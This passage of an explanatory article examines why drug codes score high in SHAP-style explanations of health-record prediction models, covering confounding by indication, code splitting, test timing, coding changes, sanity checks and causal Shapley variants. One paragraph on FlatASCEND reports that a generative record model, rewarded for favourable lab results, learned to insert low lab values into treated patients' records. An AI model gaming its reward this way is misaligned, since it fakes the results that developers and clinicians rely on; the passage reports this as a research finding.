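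An effect of timolol is plausible, but the change around 2000 is only weak evidence for it. For a better test, analysts could give timolol and prostaglandin analogues separate codes, then compare people of the same age who started them in the same year. They could also plot the yearly scores of drugs that should have no effect on the heart. If the score for moisturising cream fell in the same way, there would be little reason to attribute the fall in the eye-drop score to the drops themselves.

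### Asthma inhalers in BERT-LER

The British model had 426 drug groups. BERT-LER, which Du and colleagues published in August 2026, has about 66,000 separate drug codes. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Sanofi. They pretrained the model on about half of the 75 million patients in their dataset, teaching it to fill in codes they had hidden in the patients' records. They then trained it for particular predictions on other patients from the dataset.

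One of these tasks was to predict which adults with mild to moderate asthma would lose control of it in 2018. Every patient's asthma had been under control during 2017. The index date was 1 January 2018, and the model used up to five years of records. In the test group, 1,636 of 4,108 patients (40 percent) lost control.

Several drugs were among the highest-scoring inputs, including albuterol (a reliever inhaler called salbutamol in Britain), montelukast tablets, and inhalers that combine a steroid with a long-acting drug to open the airways. Du and colleagues explain that frequent reliever use is a sign of unstable asthma, and that patients who need combination inhalers usually have more severe disease. The high scores for these inhalers would then reflect confounding by severity.

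The definition of the outcome provides another explanation. Patients counted as losing control of their asthma if they had a serious attack, received at least six reliever prescriptions in the year, moved to a stronger treatment or had two outpatient visits with an asthma diagnosis. A patient whose doctor routinely renews inhalers and schedules two check-ups a year could therefore meet the definition without getting worse. Past prescriptions would then predict the outcome partly because they predict future prescriptions.

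The same rules limit the first explanation. Anyone who received six or more reliever prescriptions in 2017, the most recent year, did not count as having controlled asthma, so very frequent use that year can't explain albuterol's score, though frequent use in earlier years could. Analysts could test how much the definition matters by training the model to predict only emergency visits and hospital stays for asthma.

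Chronic obstructive lung disease also ranked high, even though the study was supposed to exclude people who had it. The exclusion may have missed some of the codes that hospitals use for the disease.

### How splitting a code changes the ranking

Albuterol appeared in the ranking more than once because American records use several codes for it. RxNorm codes typically identify a drug by its ingredient, strength and form, while National Drug Codes identify a particular manufacturer's product and package. Du and colleagues advise reading the scores for these codes together.

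A small example shows why. Suppose albuterol, montelukast and obesity each add 10 percentage points to a predicted risk, and a SHAP chart ranks them by the average size of their scores. With independent filling-in, a code that adds b points and appears in a share p of patients scores b(1 − p) in people who have it and −bp in everyone else. The average size is therefore

$$2\,b\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Input | Patients who have it | Average size of score |
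|---|---|---|
| Albuterol, as a single code | 40% | 4.8 |
| Montelukast | 20% | 3.2 |
| Obesity | 15% | 2.6 |
| Albuterol, each of four codes | 10% | 1.8 |

Albuterol ranks first when it has a single code. If pharmacies divide the same prescriptions equally among four codes, with one code per patient, montelukast ranks first and the albuterol codes rank third to sixth, even though every patient's predicted risk is unchanged.

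To combine the scores for the four codes, the analyst should first add them within each patient, keeping the plus and minus signs, and then average the size of the totals. This gives 4.8 again. Adding up the four bars in the chart gives 7.2, which is too high because each albuterol user also gets small negative scores for the three codes they don't have.

BERT-LER's ranking works differently. Du and colleagues average the scores that a code receives where it appears, so splitting a code need not reduce its score. But they also reduce the scores of rare codes:

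$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{average score}\times\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Here n is the number of times the code appears and k is a threshold the analyst chooses. With a threshold of 30, a single albuterol code that appears 120 times keeps 75 percent of its score. If those 120 appearances are split evenly among four codes, each code scores zero and albuterol disappears from the ranking. The penalty is a reasonable way to keep chance results for rare codes out of the chart, but analysts should group codes for the same drug before applying it.

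Merging codes can also hide a drug's association with the outcome. Suppose 10 percent of all patients have the outcome, compared with 16 percent of people taking one drug and 4 percent of people taking another. If equal numbers take each drug and the record uses one code for both, the risk among people with that code is 10 percent, the same as for patients overall, so the code scores zero.

Analysts can protect against both problems by calculating scores for individual codes, for ingredients and for drug classes. The ingredient level would combine the albuterol codes and separate timolol from the prostaglandins. Classes need more care, because beta-blockers include both timolol eye drops and tablets for angina, which treat people with different illnesses.

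### When the timing of a test predicts better than its result

A record entry can predict an outcome simply because it exists, which is called informed presence. Laboratory tests are useful for studying this because researchers can analyze the order for a test separately from its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, did this for 272 kinds of test. They included 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked who was still alive three years after that period ended.

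For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests, they were less likely to die, probably because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count shows how much timing can matter. Of the patients with a normal result at 4 am, 85.4 percent survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal results at 4 pm, at 93.0 percent for a low count and 91.4 percent for a high one. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient is ill. Night-time tests were more common among hospital inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference.

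The researchers then compared timing with results for the 210 kinds of test where they could use two consecutive tests from the same patient. One model used the results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as abnormal, and another used the hour, the day of the week and the time between the two tests.

| Which predicted survival better? | Kinds of test |
|---|---|
| Timing | 118 |
| Results | 56 |
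| Neither improved on age, sex and race | 36 |

Timing was a better predictor than the result for 56 percent of the 210 tests. The paper's headline figure is 68 percent because it leaves out the 36 tests where neither helped. Much of timing's advantage came from the interval between tests, since doctors repeat a test quickly when they are concerned. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the result or its flag for 126 kinds of test and the hour or weekday for 118.

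Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models. Timing would probably add less to a model that already had the patient's diagnoses and drugs.

### Separating a test from its value

Du and colleagues made a similar comparison in BERT-LER. They trained a version that kept every laboratory test in the record but removed the results, and a model that used only diagnoses and demographic details. The table gives the area under the curve for two asthma tasks and, for contrast, for predicting a low blood sodium result in patients at Stanford.

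| Prediction | Full model | Test results removed | Diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.622 |
| Serious attack, in patients who already had symptoms | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.665 |
| Low blood sodium | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.63 |

Test results were important for predicting sodium but made little difference to predicting loss of asthma control, where the version without them kept most of the full model's advantage over the diagnosis-only model. This doesn't show that the test orders were responsible, because that version also included drugs and procedures. Isolating the effect of the orders would require another version that kept the drugs and procedures but removed the tests completely.

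A prescription shows that the patient saw a doctor. An analyst can add the number of recent visits as an input and retrain the model. If the drug's score falls sharply, the code may have been acting partly as a sign of frequent visits. Sicker patients also see doctors more often, so a sharp fall wouldn't rule out confounding by indication.

### When a hospital changes its record system

New software can change thousands of codes at once. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced the record system in its intensive-care units, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured how the switch affected models that used data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict deaths. They used 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012, and tested each model on a later year than any in its training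 data.

With the original codes, the area under the curve for a random forest, a common type of model, fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. When the researchers used medical knowledge to group 181 codes into 68 clinical measurements, the largest fall was 0.06. Grouping also helped the other three types of model, although one still lost 0.13. Grouping the codes automatically by measurement name was less reliable.

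Testing on a random mix of years concealed much of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest had an area under the curve of 0.82 in that test, but averaged 0.76 across later years. Nestor and colleagues studied accuracy, not attribution scores, and their inputs were tests and vital signs, but the same problem could occur with drug codes. If a hospital gave beta-blockers a new code, an existing model's inputs would show patients on beta-blockers as not taking them.

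BERT-LER's data include a similar change. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015, and the model has separate codes for each version. In a five-year history that ends in January 2018, a ninth-version code is usually more than two years old. It could therefore score lower because old diagnoses matter less, not because the disease is less serious.

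### When payment changes what doctors record

Payment can change how often doctors record a diagnosis. McLintock and colleagues, cited by Agniel and colleagues, found that payments for depression screening in patients with diabetes or coronary disease greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.

This could change an antidepressant's score even if the same people take it. Before the payments, the prescription might be the only sign of depression in many records. Afterwards, more of these patients would also have the diagnosis code, and the model would split the score between the two codes. Screening may also find milder cases, which would lower the diagnosis code's score.

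McLintock and colleagues measured diagnoses, so their work doesn't show how much a model's scores would change. Developers can look for this effect by plotting the number of new diagnoses each year beside the scores for the diagnosis and its drugs. A sudden change in all of them when a payment begins would be a warning sign.

### The same drug at six health systems

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict sudden kidney injury at one American health system and tested it at five others. The systems coded their data differently, and only 1,933 of the first system's 38,920 inputs were available at all six.

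Injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, was the second most important input at the first system. The other five systems also used the drug, but the first system's code for it did not appear in their data because they recorded it with RxNorm codes that were either more specific or less specific. Comparing scores for the original code would have made vancomycin seem important only at the first system.

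Missing codes did not explain every difference between the health systems. A higher haemoglobin level was associated with more kidney injury in one system and less in another. The researchers think this may be because patients with the more serious injuries had different recorded haemoglobin levels in the two systems.

For moderate to severe kidney injury, the model's area under the curve was 0.81 on later patients at the first system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the others. Retraining it on local data generally improved accuracy. But retraining adapted the model to both local codes and local patients, so the improvement doesn't show which mattered more. Before comparing drug scores between hospitals, analysts should convert the drug records to the same ingredient codes, then train and explain a separate model at each hospital.

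### What if two hospitals agree?

If a drug scores high at two hospitals with different record systems, a local coding quirk is a less likely explanation. But this doesn't show that the drug causes the outcome. Doctors at both hospitals may follow the same guideline and give the drug to the same kinds of patient, so both hospitals' data can contain the same confounding.

In the invented cohort, suppose three hospitals have the same mix of patients and beta-blockers have no effect on heart failure. Hospitals A and B follow the same guideline, while doctors at hospital C also prescribe beta-blockers freely for other conditions.

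| Hospital | Coronary patients who take the drug | Other patients who take it | Risk in users | Risk in non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| B | 70% | 5% | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 10.5% | 6.5% |

The results from A and B match perfectly, but this isn't strong evidence that the drug is harmful. Hospital C is more informative because more people without coronary disease take the drug there, and the difference between users and non-users shrinks from almost 11 percentage points to about 4. In real data, however, hospital C's patients and record-keeping would probably differ in other ways that could also change the score.

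## Which tests of an explanation can detect the problem?

Most tests of explanation methods check faithfulness, which is whether the scores reflect what influences the model's predictions. A confounded drug code does influence those predictions, so a faithful method should give it a high score. To find out whether that score is misleading about the drug itself, an analyst needs a test that uses outside knowledge of the drug or the disease.

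### Scrambling the model

The best-known tests come from work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a model's prediction. In their first test, they replaced the trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the explanation at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than chance on new images.

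If an explanation stays the same after either change, it can't depend on what the model learned. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after this shuffling doesn't explain the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their pictures hardly changed as the researchers scrambled the model's weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model. Simple gradients passed. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the plus and minus signs when comparing pictures. When they ignored the signs, the scores still resembled the originals after scrambling, but when they kept them, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Charts of drug codes often average the absolute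 size of the scores, so an analyst who runs this test on a health-record model should keep the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, also responds to scrambled weights.

Adebayo and colleagues designed the tests to reject unsuitable methods, so passing them does not show that an explanation is right. In the invented cohort of 10,000 patients, beta-blockers have no effect on heart failure, yet in a model whose only input is the drug code, the code has a Shapley value of +8.7 percentage points for patients who take the drug. If an analyst shuffles which patients developed heart failure and retrains the model, the predicted risk is about 8 percent with or without the drug, and the Shapley value falls to about zero. SHAP therefore passes the test, even though it gave a high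 score in the original model to a drug that does not affect heart failure.

### Deletion, stability and agreement

In a deletion test, the analyst removes the highest-scoring inputs and checks whether the prediction changes more than it does when other inputs are removed at random. In a stability test, the analyst trains the model several times and compares how the inputs rank each time. The analyst can also apply several explanation methods to the same model and see whether they agree.

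Stability tests find real problems. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many models on data from the Framingham heart study. SHAP ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important inputs in one model and at the bottom in some others. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave an unstable order for 23 percent of input pairs. The paper argues that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. A diagnosis and the drug that treats it are correlated, so their order may well change between training runs.

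Models with similar accuracy can also rank inputs differently. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models whose accuracy differed by less than four percentage points and found substantial differences in which inputs mattered most. For a neural network, the overlap between the top five inputs of two retrained versions averaged only 0.38, where 1 means identical.

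Some developers therefore look for inputs that rank high every time. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), which used health records, averaged each input's rank over five splits of the data to find consistently important predictors. This helps remove chance findings, but if doctors consistently give a drug to people at high risk, its score will also be consistent.

Agreement between methods can be even less informative. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the training data, a faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures, which helped identify dogs. In a second version it was equally common on both, and in a third it was absent. All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures, whichever version the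 model had learned from. The watermark's presence explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the methods gave it, while its role in training explained at most 3 percent. The methods seem to have responded to its sharp edges. Coded records have no edges, so the finding may not carry over directly, but it shows that five methods can all highlight a feature that was no help in training.

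The harmless beta-blocker passes every one of these tests in the drug-only model:

| Test | Result in the invented cohort |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcomes and retrain | Score falls from +8.7 points to about 0 |
| Delete the code | A user's predicted risk falls from 16.7% to 6.1% |
| Retrain on new samples of 10,000 patients | Gap between users and non-users stays between about 9 and 12 points in 95% of samples |
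| Compare methods | Shapley value +8.7, integrated gradients from an empty record +10.6, deletion +10.6 |

### Signals that nobody suspects

Explanations might still help if they alerted people to something suspicious in a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting meaningless signals in images. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time.

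Attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was visible in an X-ray. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their similarity to an ideal explanation that highlighted only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But for normal models, which did not rely on the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61. On X-rays without the tag, the explanations gave little sign of a problem with the model. The methods also performed poorly on a blurred background, which has no clear shape to highlight.

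The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely". For defective models, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. Even participants who knew there might be a spurious signal did not reject the defective models when they saw attribution scores. Only those who saw a concept-based explanation, which measures how much a model relies on a feature the user names in advance, rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

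These experiments are several years old and used images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure whether an explanation reveals an unknown signal, and rated some methods more favorably. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted danger signs and alarming distractions in written descriptions of patients who needed triage. In the cases the models classified correctly, the danger signs made up 48 to 56 percent of the highest-scoring words, compared with about 33 percent in a random ranking. The distractions made up 12 to 19 percent, compared with about 25 percent in a random ranking.

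That result is encouraging, but a distraction is an easier test than a confounded drug. If a model ignores an alarming but irrelevant detail, that detail should get a low score. A beta-blocker code helps predict heart failure, so a good model may well use it. The code also looks medically reasonable, whereas anyone who notices a hospital tag at the top of a ranking can see that it is irrelevant to a child's age.

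High accuracy does not rule out the problem either, because test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

### Building a test with a known answer

A simulation can show when an explanation misleads, because the analyst decides what causes what. The analyst creates patients with an indication that raises both their chance of getting a drug and their risk of the outcome, but gives the drug itself no effect. The analyst then hides some of the diagnoses, trains a model and explains its predictions. Carriero and colleagues did this with insulin and kidney disease. Varying the share of hidden diagnoses shows how complete the records must be before the drug's score approaches zero. The results apply to real patients only if the simulated risks and prescribing habits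 are realistic.

Using real records with an invented outcome removes part of that difficulty. An analyst could keep every code in a hospital's records but replace the real outcomes with random ones, giving patients with a coronary diagnosis a 20 percent chance of the outcome and everyone else 5 percent, whatever drugs they take. The analyst then deletes the coronary diagnoses and trains the model. Any drug that scores clearly above zero is a false lead, because no drug affects the invented outcome. Beta-blockers, statins and antiplatelets would probably all score high, which would show how one missing diagnosis can affect a whole ranking.

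The analyst could also keep the real outcomes and invent a drug. For example, the analyst could add a code for a non-existent tablet to the records of 70 percent of coronary patients and 5 percent of other patients. If the model gives the code a high score, the score can't come from a drug effect. Epidemiologists use a related idea, called negative controls, with real drugs and outcomes.

A low score for the invented tablet would be less informative. The analyst can assign the tablet using only facts in the record, while a real doctor also sees how ill the patient looks. If the record has every coronary diagnosis but nothing about severity, the invented tablet may score close to zero, but a real drug that doctors give mainly to the worst cases would still score high. Unrecorded severity seems to be why the British spironolactone study failed to match the randomised trial.

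### Checking a model against known pharmacology

A third kind of test uses drugs whose effects doctors already know. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) applied it in *FlatASCEND* to a model that generates the next entries in a patient's record one at a time and was trained on data from 425,000 hospital admissions. They made two copies of a real patient's history up to a treatment decision, added one drug to the first copy and a different treatment to the second, and had the model continue each copy many times. They compared laboratory results or deaths between the two sets of continuations, using 500 patients for each of ten comparisons.

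The model sorts laboratory results into five bands, so a change of +0.1 means the average result was a tenth of a band higher.

| Drug and outcome | Change in the generated records | Expected result | Counted as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 bands | Rise | Yes |
| Steroids, blood glucose | +0.119 bands | Rise | Yes |
| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 bands | Fall | Yes |
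| Furosemide versus spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 bands | Lower with furosemide | Yes |
| Vasopressors, deaths | +6.9 points | Rise, because sicker patients get them | Yes |
| Statins in sepsis, deaths | −0.4 points | No benefit in a trial | Yes |
| Insulin, blood glucose | +0.104 bands | Fall | No |
| Anticoagulants as a group, clotting time | −0.011 bands | Rise | No |
| Steroids in sepsis, deaths | +1.4 points | Fall | No |
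| Statins, blood glucose | +0.012 bands | No change | No |

Adding insulin to a record made the model predict higher blood glucose, although insulin lowers it. This test detected the problem, unlike the tests of faithfulness. Doctors prescribe insulin to people whose glucose is already high, and Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the error to this confounding by indication.

The score of six out of ten overstates how well the model captured drug effects. The result for vasopressors, which raise dangerously low blood pressure, counted as correct because the model reproduced the higher death rate of patients who receive them, which is confounding by indication. A small but statistically significant fall in deaths with statins in sepsis counted as compatible with a trial that found no benefit, but a small, significant rise in glucose with statins counted as an error. The researchers point out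 that the model got only four of the ten right by the stricter standard of matching a drug's direct effect.

The expected answers also have to be correct. Randomised trials have linked statins to a slightly higher risk of diabetes, so "no change" may not be the right answer for glucose. A correct direction is only weak evidence when a random guess would be right half the time, and confounding can also happen to push a result in the right direction.

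Sainsbury and colleagues tried to separate drug effects from confounding by shuffling the order of the entries in each patient's history. This reduced the steroid effect on glucose from +0.155 to +0.077 bands and the diuretic effect on potassium from −0.048 to −0.022, but hardly changed the insulin result (from +0.047 to +0.054). They suggest that the model uses the patient's history when it predicts real drug effects and a general association when it predicts confounded ones. This would be a useful test if it worked for other drugs, but the evidence so far is three comparisons in 200 patients. The unshuffled insulin result was less than half as large as in the main analysis, so random variation between samples may explain some of the differences. Confounding can also depend on a patient's history, since doctors use that history when they prescribe.

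The developers also tried to improve the model's answers by rewarding it for favourable laboratory results after certain drugs. On an earlier dataset, it had got all three comparisons right, but after this training it got none right. It had learned to insert low laboratory values into the treated patients' records. A known answer works best as a test if the developers have not also used it as a training target.

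The main limitation is that analysts usually investigate a drug's score because they don't know what the drug does. A model that is right about warfarin may still be wrong about digoxin, because doctors prescribe the two drugs for different reasons.

### Would a causal version of SHAP help?

Some researchers have changed the Shapley calculation to take account of a causal diagram. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a group of inputs S as

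$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where f is the model and "do" means setting the inputs in S to the patient's values instead of observing them. The other inputs change only if the diagram has an arrow leading to them.

In the earlier two-input example, half of the people had coronary disease. Of these, 80 percent took a beta-blocker, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. If the diagram has an arrow from the disease to the drug, setting the disease to "yes" raises the chance of taking the drug to 80 percent, but setting the drug to "yes" leaves the chance of disease at 50 percent. The table shows the drug's score for a patient who has both codes.

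| Model | Independent SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both codes | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Uses the diagnosis only | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Uses the drug only | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The causal version no longer gives the drug a score for being a sign of the diagnosis. But if the model relies on the drug code, the drug still scores 4.2, even if it has no effect on patients, because the method explains the model's prediction rather than the patient's risk.

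Heskes and colleagues don't require a complete diagram, but the analyst has to put the inputs in at least a rough causal order and say whether inputs at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. They show that four different diagrams can fit the same data and still give different scores. If the analyst assumed that the diagnosis and the drug shared a hidden cause, rather than that one caused the other, the last column of the table would match the first.

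Other versions explain the patient's outcome instead of the model's prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. If the glucose reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it already explains the reading. With ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates at one breakfast therefore appears to protect against diabetes. cc-Shapley sets the other inputs instead of observing them, which reduces the score for breakfast to zero.

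It doesn't do the same for a confounded drug. The method still observes the drug itself, so the drug's ordinary association with the outcome remains part of its score. A different method, do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets the drug as well. For a coronary patient on the harmless beta-blocker in the invented cohort, the drug's scores would be:

| Method | Diagnosis recorded | Diagnosis missing from data and diagram |
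|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | 0 | +8.7 |
| Conditional SHAP | +4.3 | +8.7 |
| Causal Shapley | 0 | +8.7 |
| cc-Shapley | +4.3 | +8.7 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | +8.7 |

When the diagnosis is missing, the drug is the only input left, so every method assigns all the credit to it and gives the same wrong answer about its effect. Adding the missing diagnosis to the diagram would show the analyst that the score is unreliable, but not which patients have the disease. Martin and Haufe assume no hidden confounders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists how attribution interacts with unobserved confounding as an open problem.

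Learning the diagram from data doesn't solve this either. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two become independent once other recorded variables are held constant. If the data include the coronary diagnosis, the algorithm could remove the direct link between beta-blockers and heart failure. But it could not tell from these three variables alone whether the disease leads to the prescription or the reverse, so the drug might still get some credit. Without the diagnosis, the direct link would stay.

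*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each recorded characteristic contributes to the bias in a treatment's apparent effect. This is a more limited question, but it may be more useful in practice. In the invented cohort, the method would attribute the whole 10.6-point gap between users and non-users to coronary disease. But it assumes that adjusting for everything in the record removes all the bias, so it can't measure bias from anything unrecorded.

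### Do the highlighted codes make clinical sense?

Developers often ask clinicians whether a ranking looks reasonable. Kim, Shim and colleagues did this in *General-Purpose Retrieval-Enhanced Medical Prediction Model Using Near-Infinite History* (2023) for REMed, a model that selects the most useful entries from a long intensive-care record before making its predictions. They showed two professors and a clinical fellow the 250 most common codes in each of two datasets and asked each to choose the 30 most important.

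On average, two clinicians had 12.8 of their 30 codes in common, and the model's top 30 shared 10.9 codes with a clinician's list. Random choices would share only 3.6. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had different but valid priorities. Codes with overlapping meanings probably also lowered the agreement, because one person may choose "heart rate" and another "heart rate alert". A model could therefore differ from one expert on most codes and still agree with that expert almost as well as another expert does.

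In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted codes with a prepared list of clinically relevant ones. They trained a second model to imitate a large health-record model, ran SHAP on the imitation, and found that the share of highlighted entries on the list was about 0.3. They describe this as good alignment with clinical knowledge, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many entries would match by chance. The figure also depends on how often each code appears, so a few common tests could account for much of it. And because the SHAP scores describe the imitation, they may miss something the original model does.

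Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that a drug's score reflects its effect. Clinicians know that people on beta-blockers often have heart disease, so they could reasonably rate the drug's code as an important predictor of heart failure. They might also think of a biological explanation after seeing the ranking. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, for example, someone could have thought of a way for insulin to damage the kidneys.

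Clinicians are more likely to spot a problem when a score contradicts what they know, as when asthma appeared to protect people with pneumonia. A harmless drug that scores high because very ill people take it may not look strange to them.

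## How can an analyst find out why a particular drug scores high?

Suppose a model predicts heart attacks and strokes, and antiplatelet drugs come near the top of its ranking, as they did in the study of antipsychotic users. The score could come from the vascular disease that led to the prescription, from warning symptoms of a stroke, from harm that the drug causes, or from the way clinics keep their records. An analyst can test these explanations in order, starting with the cheapest checks:

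1. Write down the rival explanations, and what result would count against each, before running any tests.
2. Fix the index date, and remove anything that staff recorded after it.
3. List the reasons doctors have for prescribing the drug, and check whether the record contains each of them.
4. Add the missing indications and retrain the model.
5. Retrain with longer lag windows.
6. Compare people who have just started the drug with people who have just started another drug for the same condition.
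7. Run negative controls, for example by checking whether the drug also predicts an outcome it can't affect.
8. Look up randomised trials. If there are none, design one on paper and imitate it with the records.

Retraining a model shows what the drug code stands for in that model, but finding out how the drug affects patients requires comparing treatments. The table shows what an analyst would expect to see if only one explanation applied.

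| Test | Illness behind the prescription | Early symptoms of the outcome | Harm from the drug | Recording habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add missing indications | Score falls | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless the new codes come from the same visits |
| Lengthen the lag window | Little change if the illness is long-standing | Score falls sharply | Score falls if the harm is quick | Score falls if recent visits matter most |
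| Compare with a drug for the same condition | Difference shrinks | Difference shrinks if both drugs treat the same symptoms | Difference remains, unless both drugs cause the harm | Difference shrinks if both drugs need similar visits |
| Check an outcome the drug can't affect | Association only if the illness also affects that outcome | Usually no association | No association | Association likely |
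| Randomised trial | No harm, possibly a benefit | No harm | Harm | No harm |

Several explanations often apply at once, so a drug's score may drop partially in more than one test. Comparing different years and hospitals can also help reveal recording habits.

### Adding the missing diagnoses

Doctors prescribe antiplatelets after a heart attack or a stroke caused by a clot, after fitting a stent, and for narrowed arteries in the legs. Some also prescribe them to people without vascular disease who are at high risk of developing it. The record probably has a code for an old heart attack, but it may lack one for a stent fitted at another hospital. Pharmacy records don't include aspirin bought without a prescription, so the model may treat some users as non-users.

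These numbers are invented, except that the drug's benefits roughly match those in randomised trials. Of 10,000 adults, 1,000 have vascular disease. Half of these have had a heart attack or stroke, and the other half have a stent or narrowed leg arteries. Without an antiplatelet, 20 percent of people with vascular disease and 5 percent of everyone else would have a heart attack or stroke within five years. The drug cuts this risk by a quarter in people with vascular disease and by 12 percent in everyone else. Doctors prescribe the drug to 400 people in each half of the vascular disease group and to 500 people without vascular disease.

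| Codes in the model | People compared | Risk in users | Risk in non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug only | Everyone | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Drug, heart attack and stroke | Diagnosis coded | 15% | 20% |
| Drug, heart attack and stroke | No diagnosis coded | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Drug and every vascular diagnosis | Diagnosis coded | 15% | 20% |
| Drug and every vascular diagnosis | No diagnosis coded | 4.4% | 5.0% |

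When the model has only the drug code, antiplatelets appear to double the risk. After the analyst adds heart attacks and strokes, the drug still looks harmful in people with neither diagnosis coded, because 400 of the 900 users in that group have a stent or narrowed arteries. Once the model has every diagnosis, the drug lowers the predicted risk in both groups.

The analyst has to retrain the model each time an input is added, because the existing model wasn't trained on it. Retraining without the drug code is also useful. If the model stays just as accurate, other inputs carry the same information, but this doesn't show whether the drug is harmful.

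A lag window can identify a different group of patients. Some people start an antiplatelet after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode of stroke-like symptoms that can come before a stroke. Suppose 60 people without a coded diagnosis started the drug for this reason in the month before the index date, and 9 of them (15 percent) later have a stroke. A three-month window would exclude these prescriptions. If the drug's score then falls, warning symptoms or rapid harm from the drug probably contributed to the original score.

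### When a lower score is misleading

A drug's score can fall after retraining even though the drug is harmful. Suppose a drug adds 6 percentage points to the risk of a heart attack, and 980 of its 1,000 users also take a stomach-protecting tablet that has no effect on the heart. If the analyst adds the tablet as an input and retrains the model, it may add 3 points for each code, which would halve the drug's score even though its harm hasn't changed.

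The analyst can't distinguish this from confounding using the scores alone, because adding a genuine indication also moves credit. The analyst needs to look at people who have only one of the two codes. If the drug raises the risk, people who take it without the stomach tablet will still have a high risk. But there are only 20 such people here, so a few more or fewer heart attacks would change the answer.

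Adjusting for a drug's consequences can also hide its harm. Antiplatelets can cause bleeding, which can lead to anaemia, and anaemia strains the heart. If the model includes anaemia that developed during treatment, any harm through bleeding will count towards the anaemia code rather than the drug. The analyst should therefore adjust only for facts from before the first prescription, not for everything before an index date that falls years into treatment.

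### Double machine learning

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a tutorial on this problem in the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew. Discounts, advertising spending and bug reports ranked highest. Advertising had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the business spent more of it on customers who used the product heavily or had recently had an upgrade, and those customers were more likely to renew anyway. A drug can score high in the same way, with its indication in the role of heavy use.

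Dillon and colleagues then used double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and check whether the leftover spending predicts the leftover renewals.

If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than expected would renew more often than expected. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

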